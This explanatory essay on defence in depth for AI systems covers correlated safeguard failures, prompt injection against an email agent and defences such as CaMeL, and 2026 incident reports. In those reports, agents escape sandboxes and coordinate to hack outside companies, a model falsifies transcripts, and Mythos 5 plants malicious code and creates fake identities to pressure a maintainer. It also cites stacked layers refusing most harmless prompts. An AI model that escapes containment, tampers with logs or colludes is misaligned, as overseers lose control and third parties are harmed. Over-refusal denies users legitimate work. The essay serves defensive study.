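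The attacker does much better if he learns. In Lohn's second model, once he finds a way past a layer he can use it in every later attempt. He defeats the layers one by one, and the expected number of failures along the way is

n(1 − p)/p.

For the same six layers, this comes to only 54 failures, and a seventh layer adds nine more. Staged attacks have already succeeded against pipelines of AI safeguards, according to research that Alotaibi and Ahmed review.

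Those 54 failures can still protect the system if someone notices them. If each has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of getting through all six layers unnoticed is 0.95⁵⁴, or about 6%. In Lohn's larger example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The probability that even one attacker succeeds is less than 5%. Doubling the number of layers reduces that probability to roughly one in 100 million.

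These figures depend on assumptions that favour the defender. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share discoveries, that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching someone, and that each attempt carries a fresh chance of detection. If 1% of the 100,000 attackers used a method that the monitors couldn't recognise, those 1,000 would eventually get through however many layers there were. An attacker who obtains copies of the model and its filters can also test attacks on his own computer, where the defender can't detect failed attempts. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted work factor calculations for similar reasons.

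Defenders also can't assume they will detect an attack. CISA (2024), the American cybersecurity agency, describes an exercise in which its own team of attackers took control of a federal organisation's Windows network. The organisation's staff did not notice them during the first phase. CISA concluded that organisations need varied layers of protection, but more layers would have given staff little extra time to respond, because they did not know they were under attack.

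Experiments with human attackers give layering some support. Around 2000, DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested specific claims about network defence, and in many of the tests a team of attackers took part in every phase (Kewley and Bouchard, *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary*, 2001). *Layering Boundary Protections* (Johnson and Benzinger, 2000) describes a DARPA experiment in which researchers protected a network's boundary with a series of layers. The results tended to confirm that the layers' protection against outside attacks was cumulative. However, attackers often had opportunities to bypass the layers altogether, and Johnson and Benzinger claimed only "limited corroboration" for the idea.

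Rubel, Ihde and Harp report in *Generating Policies for Defense in Depth* that a system with three kinds of layer withstood a sustained attack by a red team. The layers were firewalls on each computer, limits on what each running program could do, and rules inside the applications. To stop the layers' settings from conflicting, the researchers favoured deriving them all from one specification, but an error in that specification could then weaken every layer.

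### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested AI safeguards against attackers that knew which safeguards they faced. They tried to get Vicuna-7B, an open model, to give harmful answers to 100 requests, then repeated the main tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. Both models are old and small, released in 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as the main target because it refuses less readily, and they couldn't measure whether two safeguards fail together if one of them never fails.

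The strongest of the seven safeguards was a guard classifier, a separate language model trained to judge whether prompts and answers are harmful. Two filters examined the prompt's text, and two probes examined the target model's internal activity. Another added an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The last ran the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returned a response that agreed with the majority.

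When people ask whether safeguards fail together, they may mean any of three things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each separately.

| Question | Test | Result on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same harmful answers past each layer? | Attack each layer separately, with prompts made for that layer | No pair of layers clearly exceeded the correlation between repeat attacks on the unprotected model |
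| Do the layers miss the same prompt? | Give all the layers the same 800 prompts | Four layers blocked few or none, and the classifier blocked 786 |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Attack the whole stack | 2.3% of attempts succeeded with the classifier included, and 57% without it |

The first test needs a baseline, because attacks on any two layers will tend to succeed on the same requests if the model gives some harmful answers more readily than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the unprotected model three times and found an average correlation of 0.62 between the runs. For the 15 pairs of layers that did not include the classifier, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was 0.026 above the baseline, much less than the uncertainty in the measurements.

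With a correlation of 0.62, these layers are far from independent. But the experiment gives no evidence that any two layers share a weakness specific to that pair. Differences in how easily the model gave each harmful answer accounted for about 71% of the correlation.

In the second test, the correlation between one filter and one probe was misleading. Neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the model responded exactly as it would have without them. Their φ was 1, which would normally suggest an identical blind spot. Replacing one of them to make the stack more diverse would still leave the other doing nothing.

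In the third test, the full stack let through 2.3%, barely better than the classifier alone at 3.0%, and the difference could easily be chance. Without the classifier, the other six layers let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone and 74% for the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted only 47% for the six layers, by counting the requests on which the attacks had beaten all six in separate tests.

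They attribute the gap to layers interacting once someone assembles them. Some of it may instead come from luck in the attacks. Two attacks on the unprotected model each succeed on about 74% of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62 they both succeed on only

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

Counting the requests on which every attack succeeds therefore gives too low a figure even without any layers. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the prediction would have overestimated how well the stack protects against attacks.

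The classifier's good result also depended on the attacker. A second automated attack got past it on 19% of attempts, using a median of 24 prompts per request compared with 720 for the first. The second attack succeeded on 22% of attempts against the unprotected model, so the classifier seems to have made little difference to it. That comparison may understate the classifier's effect, because in the main experiment attacks on a protected model started from prompts that had already worked without protection. Even so, a developer who had tested only the first attack would have trusted this layer far too much.

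The study can't establish how a current commercial system would perform. It covers single prompts rather than long conversations, and relies mostly on an automated grader to identify harmful answers. None of the seven layers monitored accounts or banned users, so the attacker could fail hundreds of times without any risk. A company that runs its own model can make failed attempts risky by monitoring accounts and banning users. Lohn's calculation depends on this kind of protection.

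### The cost in false refusals

A layer that blocks attacks can also block legitimate work. *Addressing Both Sides of the Cybersecurity Equation* warns that organisations may add defences that provide little security at an unacceptable cost, and that new defences may have harmful side effects when combined with old ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both problems.

They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The unprotected Vicuna model refused 8% of them. When each of the seven layers was tested separately, the model refused 60% of the prompts with at least one layer. The full stack refused 83%, more than a developer might expect from the separate tests, including 23 prompts that the model had answered with each layer on its own. Two of the layers change how the model answers instead of blocking prompts, and together they caused refusals that neither caused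 alone.

Layers together cause fewer false refusals when they make the same mistakes, because a harmless prompt that triggers two layers is still refused only once. If the seven layers had refused independently, 81% of the prompts would have triggered at least one of them, instead of 60%. A layer that differs from the others may therefore be the most useful against attacks and also the most annoying to users.

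Compared with the classifier alone, the full stack reduced successful attacks from 3.0% to 2.3% but raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. Few developers would accept that trade-off. Ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals, because they send fewer prompts that resemble harmful ones. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but refused all 500 harmless prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried.

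### Could the model itself be the common cause?

In all these cases the attacker is outside the system, but a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could attack from inside. If it were capable enough, it might try to get past every safeguard, and its aims would then be a single cause of failure for them all. Dung and Mai's analysis includes related conditions, such as models that feign good behaviour.

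The model's aims would be the root cause, but a common-cause failure also needs a coupling factor, which here means a way for the model to affect every layer. There might be several. Reasoning monitors, action monitors and output classifiers all examine what the model produces, so a model that can make a harmful plan look harmless to one may be able to do so for the others. A judge model might be a copy of the model it checks, with the same aims. The model might also have access to the computers that run its monitors, and could then act like the corrupted root server that subverts the rest.

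The argument also requires the model to pursue its aims consistently. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand, each time for a different reason, is more like a machine with many small faults. A misaligned model would also have to work out which safeguards it faces and get past them with few failures, because one recorded attempt might lead its developers to withdraw it.

A fixed rule outside the model would still be an obstacle. If a bank's software rejects any payment above $100 and the model can't change the limit, the model would have to find a flaw in that software to make a larger payment, as any other attacker would.

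Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model has both the aims and the ability to defeat every layer. Otherwise, three independent layers each miss 1% of harmful actions. The expected joint miss rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

Adding a fourth layer that such a model could also defeat would leave this figure almost unchanged. The developer would have to make such a model less likely or add a layer that it can't defeat. The 2% is also a judgment of the kind Littlewood and Strigini describe, because no developer has enough such models to estimate the figure by counting them.

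A common cause of this kind would give developers one advantage. If they catch a model deliberately deceiving its monitors, they have reason to distrust every copy of it, whereas catching one outside attacker usually reveals little about the next.

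## What do the access-control principles demand of AI agents?

Suppose Maria runs a small company and has an AI agent that can read and send her email, open her files and run code. She asks it to add up this week's invoices and email the total to Tom, her accountant. One invoice contains a line in tiny print telling the agent to send the salary folder to an outside address. Planting instructions in material an agent will read is called prompt injection. If it works, the agent sends the folder with Maria's full authority, just as the program in the earlier example used Anna's authority to give away her prices.

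Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for programs whose purpose a designer could state in advance, but the purpose of Maria's agent depends on what she asks it to do. The agent's language model also receives her instructions and the text of the invoice as one stream of words, with nothing that reliably marks which words have authority. Six of the 1975 principles still give useful guidance, though each is harder to follow for an agent than for an ordinary program.

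### Six principles and one agent

Under least privilege, the agent should be able only to read one mail folder and send one message to Tom. If it has no access to the salary folder, the planted instruction fails even if the model obeys it. But Maria may next ask the agent to arrange a trip to Berlin, which could involve her calendar, a scan of her passport and a payment. Nobody can list all such privileges in advance, but granting access for each task and withdrawing it afterwards is safer than giving the agent all of Maria's access, although somebody then has to work out what each task needs. Developers can apply the same principle to their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

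Complete mediation requires a check on every action. An email to Tom is easy to check because it is a single action with a visible recipient. Code is harder to check because a program, once approved, may open hundreds of files and contact other computers. The operating system and the network therefore have to check what the program does while it runs. An agent also makes the source of a request harder to identify. The mail system can establish that a request came from Maria's agent, but not whether the idea came from Maria or from the invoice.

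With fail-safe defaults, an agent can reach only the files, tools and addresses that someone has allowed. Anthropic, for example, sets its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A person who is wrongly refused access usually complains, but an agent may look for another route. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that its agents could become more likely to join in forbidden activity as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. Refusing access is still safer, but the agent needs a way to report that it is stuck, and operators should treat repeated refusals as a warning.

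The same principle applies to alarms. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds, so that the agent stops by default.

To apply separation of privilege, Maria could require her own approval for any message that leaves the company. But if she must approve fifty actions a day, she will probably stop reading them carefully, and she may have only the agent's description of each one. She is more likely to notice a problem if the agent asks only about actions she can't undo. A judge model could approve the rest without getting tired, but it may read text written by the same attacker, and in Yang's tests judge models often missed the same actions.

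The principle of least common mechanism becomes important if Tom has an agent too. If both agents keep notes in one shared memory, an instruction planted in Maria's invoice could reach Tom's agent through those notes. Smith noted that cheap computers had made sharing less necessary, but agents make it convenient again, since a developer can run thousands of them on the same services with the same login. Sharing is sometimes also the purpose of the system, because agents that divide up a job have to exchange information.

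Compromise recording requires a log that the agent can't alter. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable tool use, logs that reveal tampering and records of each version of the rules among the requirements for holding someone accountable. Software outside the agent should write the log, because an agent that can run code may also be able to edit its own files. Somebody must then search the log, but a busy agent can produce far more text than a person can read.

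### Enforcing limits outside the model

Baracaldo calls it "Pretty Please" enforcement when a rule exists only in the model's instructions, and places this at the soft end of a scale. The hard end is software that applies a rule the same way every time, at a point the agent can't avoid. Some rules can only be enforced softly. For example, no known mechanism can guarantee that a model never flatters its users, and researchers are still working out what counts as flattery. But a rule about who may delete a database is precise, so a developer can enforce it in software and has little justification for relying on instructions alone.

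The research designs CaMeL, FIDES and Progent put precise rules in software around the model. CaMeL separates the decision about what to do from the data the agent handles. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's three parts, which would handle Maria's request as follows.

1. A privileged model reads her request and nothing else. It writes a plan: find this week's invoices, extract the amounts, add them up and email the total to Tom.
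2. A quarantined model reads the invoices and extracts the amounts. It has no tools, so it can't send anything even if it obeys the planted instruction.
3. An ordinary program, called an interpreter, carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before every tool call.

The agent doesn't send the salary folder because the plan has no step for sending it. The third part matters when an attacker tampers with data that the plan does use. For example, the agent may have to look up Tom's address in an old email where an attacker has planted a false one. The plan still looks correct, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted message and can refuse to send confidential figures to it. These checks use capabilities, here meaning tags that stay with a piece of data and determine what the agent may do with it.

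This is more precise than a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and services a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can permit email but block a particular message because of where its contents came from. It also treats the model as a black box, so its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

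*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, while agents completed tasks about as well as they did without it. How much CaMeL restricts an agent will depend on the kind of work. Adding up invoices suits CaMeL because the privileged model can write the plan from Maria's request alone. If she asks the agent to do whatever Tom's latest email says, the privileged model can't plan the work without reading untrusted text. The developer must then refuse the task, ask Maria to confirm each step or weaken the separation between the privileged model and untrusted text.

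FIDES also tracks where data came from, and labels it by how trusted and how confidential it is. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits those labels. If the agent has read an untrusted invoice, a rule can stop it from sending email until Maria approves. This leaves the agent freer to plan as it goes, but a single untrusted document can restrict much of what it does afterwards, and an agent that mostly reads messages from strangers may soon need permission for almost everything.

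Progent puts its rules on the tools, and software checks each call and its details against them. A rule might let the agent send email only to Tom, or read files only in the invoice folder. This is least privilege in a form that an administrator can easily read. But somebody has to write rules for each task, and the agent can't finish if they are too narrow, while rules that are too broad allow the attack. A language model could write them from Maria's request, but its mistakes would end up in the rules.

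All three designs depend on the software that does the checking, so economy of mechanism applies to it. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that this restricted form still has features that make a plan hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where data goes. It recommends a smaller language designed for security.

None of these designs can check whether the data is true or the task is a good idea. If a supplier's invoice lists $9,000 instead of $900, the agent will add the wrong amount and send Tom the wrong total, and every check will pass. If Maria herself asks for something harmful, the designs still treat her request as trusted. A permitted action, such as sending an accurate email to her largest customer, can also be disastrous. Handling these cases still requires people, judge models or the model's own training,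 all of which can fail.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had told them to. OpenAI described the events in a report, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

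The test had several layers of protection, but others that OpenAI uses in its products were absent.

| Layer | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| No direct internet access | Agents reached the internet through a shared service for software packages |
| A separate sandbox for each agent | Agents exchanged messages through the same service |
| Controls on outgoing traffic | They stopped one agent's direct attempt, but it then got out through the same service |
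| Security monitoring | It raised alerts, but staff did not stop the activity in time |
| Classifiers, product instructions and automatic review of actions | OpenAI had left them out to measure the models' full abilities |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | OpenAI had used it mainly for internal coding, not for this kind of research |

The first three layers all depended on the package service, although they look separate. OpenAI provided the service so that agents could install software without contacting the internet. METR understands that it was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Until early July, many agents also used the same login. In common-cause failure terms, the service was the coupling factor, because agents that got control of it could defeat their isolation from both the internet and each other.

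The messages made every other weakness worse. When calculating the cost of an attack, Lohn assumed that attackers do not share discoveries, but these agents passed on logins and working methods within hours. The messages also drew agents away from the tasks OpenAI had given them. This resembles prompt injection, except that the misleading text came from other copies of the models, not an outside attacker.

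OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On June 27, the staff on call traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the package service had failed under heavy use, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it without the shared login. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages.

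Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI began to uncover its role after an alert on July 19 about unusual account activity in its research systems. The agents' actions in those systems had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. The next day its staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Less than three hours after the first alert on July 19, agents had also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, from the same store that held credentials for the package service. That put monitoring, one of the remaining layers, at risk too.

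Reason's distinction between latent conditions and triggers helps explain why the July 5 repairs failed. The trigger was the discovery of a new flaw in the package service on or shortly before July 8. The latent conditions were older: agents still shared the service, the test still contained tasks that may have been impossible, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages were among these. The repairs dealt with a known flaw and the shared login but left the latent conditions in place, and the agents found another way out within two days.

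OpenAI thinks its missing layers would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A second model that reviews actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Classifiers that block hacking, one of the missing layers, could not have been used because they would have blocked the test itself, so a developer that wants to measure hacking ability has to rely more on containment.

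The two accounts differ on whether the agents damaged the records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by making a tool call look like a different command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if they refer to different records. For compromise recording, an investigator needs at least one log that the agents cannot reach.

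METR's review also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the week from July 7. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's investigation and its earlier incidents were outside their scope, so the account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent controls. It is adding one layer of network isolation around each sandbox and another in the wider computing cluster, with measures to prevent agents from changing either. This is a clear improvement if no single administrator account or configuration mistake can open both.

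### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out of anything.

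Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It had no adequate process for checking that the environment was closed, and no monitor that could intervene during a test. It had deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with its products. The prompts did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The only instruction that might have helped, a statement in each prompt that the model had no internet access, made matters worse. When the configuration failed, this statement became false, and the models tended to treat the real systems they found as part of a simulation. One mistake had therefore removed the network barrier and made the prompt misleading. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first remains a valid instruction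 when the connection is open.

Nobody detected the incidents while they were happening, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The logs made these searches possible, but the January incident had gone unnoticed in them for about seven months.

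The open connection, the false statement in the prompt and the lack of live monitoring were all latent conditions. The trigger differed from case to case. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it. If the connection had been closed, the shared name would have done no harm.

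Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which it published in September, put more of the responsibility on the models. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran the test from various points and added clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

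An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran the test, the model continued attacking in most runs, so the one good outcome was weak evidence that safety training is reliable as the last layer.

Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers from one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the automatic action check from its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of them. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Because the monitor relied on the reasoning it was meant to check, an error in that reasoning could cause both the model and the monitor to fail.

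Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, which brings the test closer to complete mediation and fail-safe defaults. The company also asks its partners to check the configuration before every test, have the model try to escape under supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. The last two requests address latent conditions, because a supervised escape attempt may reveal a gap before an accident happens, and confirming that a task is solvable may remove a reason for the model to look for one.

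### An attack that needed someone's approval

In another test in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without its usual safeguards. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The findings were published on October 23.

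The code needed approval from the project's maintainer. This is separation of privilege, since writing the code was not enough to get it accepted. The model therefore created fake identities to pressure the maintainer. According to Anthropic, the attack did not succeed. But if a maintainer relies on other people's opinions of a change, an agent that can invent those people controls part of the approval as well as the code.

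When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The institute found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged the possible harm and carried on. A test that needs the open internet can't use a closed network as a layer, so it depends on other ways to stop the model in time. For such tests, Anthropic now says it will first work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

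## Can a safety integrity level be claimed for a system that learns and changes?

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to these incidents by adding layers, and a customer or regulator might reasonably ask how often each new layer will fail. The builder of an emergency shutdown system would answer with a safety integrity level (SIL). Testing can measure a judge model's miss rate, but a SIL also requires a suitable architecture and evidence of careful development.

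### What IEC 61508 takes for granted

Suppose a shutdown function has to close a valve within two seconds when the pressure passes 150 bar. Its specification fits in one sentence. A programmer writes code to meet it, a reviewer can point to the lines that implement it, and a tester can try 149 and 151 bar. The program stays the same until someone changes it, so last year's test results still apply.

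A judge model that has to block dangerous requests has no such specification. Its developer can write "refuse to help with serious crimes" but can't list every request this covers, so the developer uses training examples. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, explains that such functions depend less on a specification and more on data. If the data leaves out an important case, the model may get that case wrong, and the developer has no complete specification that would reveal the gap. Adding data can also do harm, because training gives common cases more weight as they accumulate, and the model may then overlook extreme but critical conditions.

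A reviewer also can't trace a requirement to one part of a learned model. Many of the numbers inside it affect many answers, so correcting one answer can change others. Reading the training program doesn't help much, because a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn", as the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Engineers gain confidence in ordinary software by analysing its code, proving properties mathematically and testing it thoroughly. Khlaaf thinks these methods do not transfer to learned models, but that developers should still apply them to the surrounding software. She mentions a case in which a coding error produced an invalid number and caused uncontrolled acceleration.

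Some models continue to learn while in use. ISO/IEC warns that this undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Developers can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed between releases, as is usual for language models. The probability of each response to a given prompt then stays the same, but a language model usually generates its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

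A developer can't produce the evidence IEC 61508 requires for a learned model, but this doesn't prove that learned models are less reliable than ordinary programs. A learned detector may recognise people in places where no hand-written program could, and ISO/IEC's report treats AI as a possible source of new ways to reduce risk.

### What the rules allow

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current. Its part on software includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of design techniques. The standard makes no recommendation about it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers can still use a technique marked this way, but they have to justify it to their assessor. The entry is about programs that predict and correct faults in a running system, so it doesn't settle whether a learned model may itself be the safety function. According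 to ISO/IEC, some other functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

TR 5469 was the first attempt by ISO and IEC to deal directly with the functional safety of AI systems. It offers guidance rather than requirements and sorts AI technology into three classes according to the evidence developers can produce.

| Class | What developers can show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are enough | A short decision tree that an engineer can read in full |
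| II | Existing standards are not enough, but other known methods can supply the missing evidence | A fixed image classifier that detects people in one well-lit room |
| III | No known set of methods can supply the evidence | A judge model that decides whether any text is dangerous |

A system's class can depend on how well people understand the problem. If a model predicts a motor's temperature from its current, engineers can check its predictions against known physics. They can't do this when there is no scientific theory of what the model predicts.

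The report also classifies how the AI is used. At level A, the AI is part of the safety function in operation. At level B, engineers use it only to develop the function, for example to write code. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly, and at level D the designer has separated the two well enough to prevent this. Levels A and B each have two grades, depending on whether the AI's decisions can take effect automatically. An image classifier therefore needs much stronger evidence if it stops a machine than if it counts visitors.

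For AI that does not fit the existing standards, the report divides the work into three stages: collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. Developers decide what properties the system needs at each stage, then choose methods and acceptance criteria for them. This falls far short of a SIL because developers choose the properties case by case.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these classes. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the scope of a 2025 draft of Part 1 for comment, under the title *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It offers no route for class III software. A note adds that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware running any of the three classes. A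 customer could therefore run a class III model on a processor sold as suitable for SIL 3 functions, but the model would not gain a SIL from the processor. BSI's scope for the draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear because it lists classes II and III beside class I without separate conditions.

The third edition had not been published by early October 2026, so there is no final text to settle this. Voting on several parts is due to close on 13 November, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the changes to Part 1, but describes it as part of the scope, with references to outside guidance. The new edition is therefore unlikely to contain a complete method for developers of AI systems.

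The TS 22440 series is meant to supply more of that method. According to BSI, a joint group from the international committees on AI and on functional safety is writing it. The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Its third part, which contains examples, was still an ISO/IEC committee draft when a comment period closed in April 2026. If the series comes out after the third edition, developers of class II software will have to wait for the requirements that the edition refers them to.

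Carmakers already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It calls for a structured assurance argument, much the same as a safety case, that uses evidence to show the system is safe enough for a stated use. The document covers numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and treats datasets as something engineers must specify, check and maintain. It also includes periodic re-evaluation of the argument and a procedure for retraining, revalidating and reapproving a system already on the road.

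### How far testing can go

A developer might try to avoid these difficulties by ignoring how the model was built and simply testing it. Suppose a layer fails on each demand with an unknown probability p, and a tester gives it n demands chosen at random from those it will meet in use. If the demands are independent, the probability that it handles all of them correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

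(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 300 demands without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 1%. If the system fails once, the same claim requires considerably more demands.

| PFD to be shown with 95% confidence | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 470 |
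| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Demonstrating a PFD of 10⁻⁴, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. A plant that tests an emergency valve once a year could never run that many tests. AI developers can send 30,000 prompts to a classifier much more easily. Their main difficulty is meeting the conditions that make the calculation valid.

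The test demands have to resemble the real ones, and a collection of known attacks may not. Even without an attacker, the fixed rules in Yang's study did far worse on the third collection of actions, which covered subjects the rules weren't written for. A tester who had used only the first two collections could have calculated a narrow but misleading bound.

Somebody also has to recognise each failure. This is easy for a valve, which either closes or doesn't, but people often disagree about whether a text or an action is dangerous. For the same third collection, a second person labelled 224 cases without seeing the original labels and disagreed with 31 (14%) of them. The researchers discarded these cases, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also removes cases that are probably harder than average. Nobody can show that a layer fails only once in 10,000 demands when people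 disagree about one case in seven.

Testing is also a weak basis for very strong claims about ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and an observer had no reason beforehand to prefer one failure rate over another. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

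t/(t + s).

When s = t, this is one half, so a program that has worked perfectly for a year has only about an even chance of doing so for another. An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could claim more, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier belief, not the test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Aircraft designers may need software that fails less than once in a billion hours. By the calculation above, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years. Butler and Finelli also considered using several programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. This requires evidence that the programs fail independently,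 which testers could get only by observing extremely rare joint failures.

Few AI safeguards need to be that reliable. For a classifier that deals with accidental misuse in one kind of conversation, a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen tests can support a useful claim about its miss rate under stated conditions. A SIL would require other evidence as well.

### A conventional guard around a learned model

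Engineers usually claim no SIL for the AI and put a conventional safety function around it. Suppose a learned model steers a factory robot arm, and people sometimes step within the arm's reach. A laser scanner detects them, and a sensor measures the arm's speed. If the arm moves faster than 250 mm per second while someone is near, a simple controller cuts the power.

This works because the danger depends on two things that ordinary equipment can measure, and because stopping the arm is normally safe. The guard's response doesn't depend on why the arm is moving too fast. Engineers can therefore calculate the guard's PFD, develop its program by the standard's methods and claim a SIL for it, even though the model may misread the scene in a way nobody foresaw. They have to make sure the model cannot change the guard's settings or interfere with its sensors.

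The model still affects the overall risk because it determines how often the guard has to act. Suppose the guard has a PFD of 10⁻³ and the arm exceeds the limit near a person once in 20 years. The guard will fail to stop it about once in 20,000 years. If a new version of the model makes the arm exceed the limit once in two years, the guard will fail to stop it about once in 2,000 years, even though the guard itself hasn't changed. The factory should therefore record every time the guard acts. It also needs to look for dangers that the speed limit does not cover, such as a slow arm holding a sharp tool.

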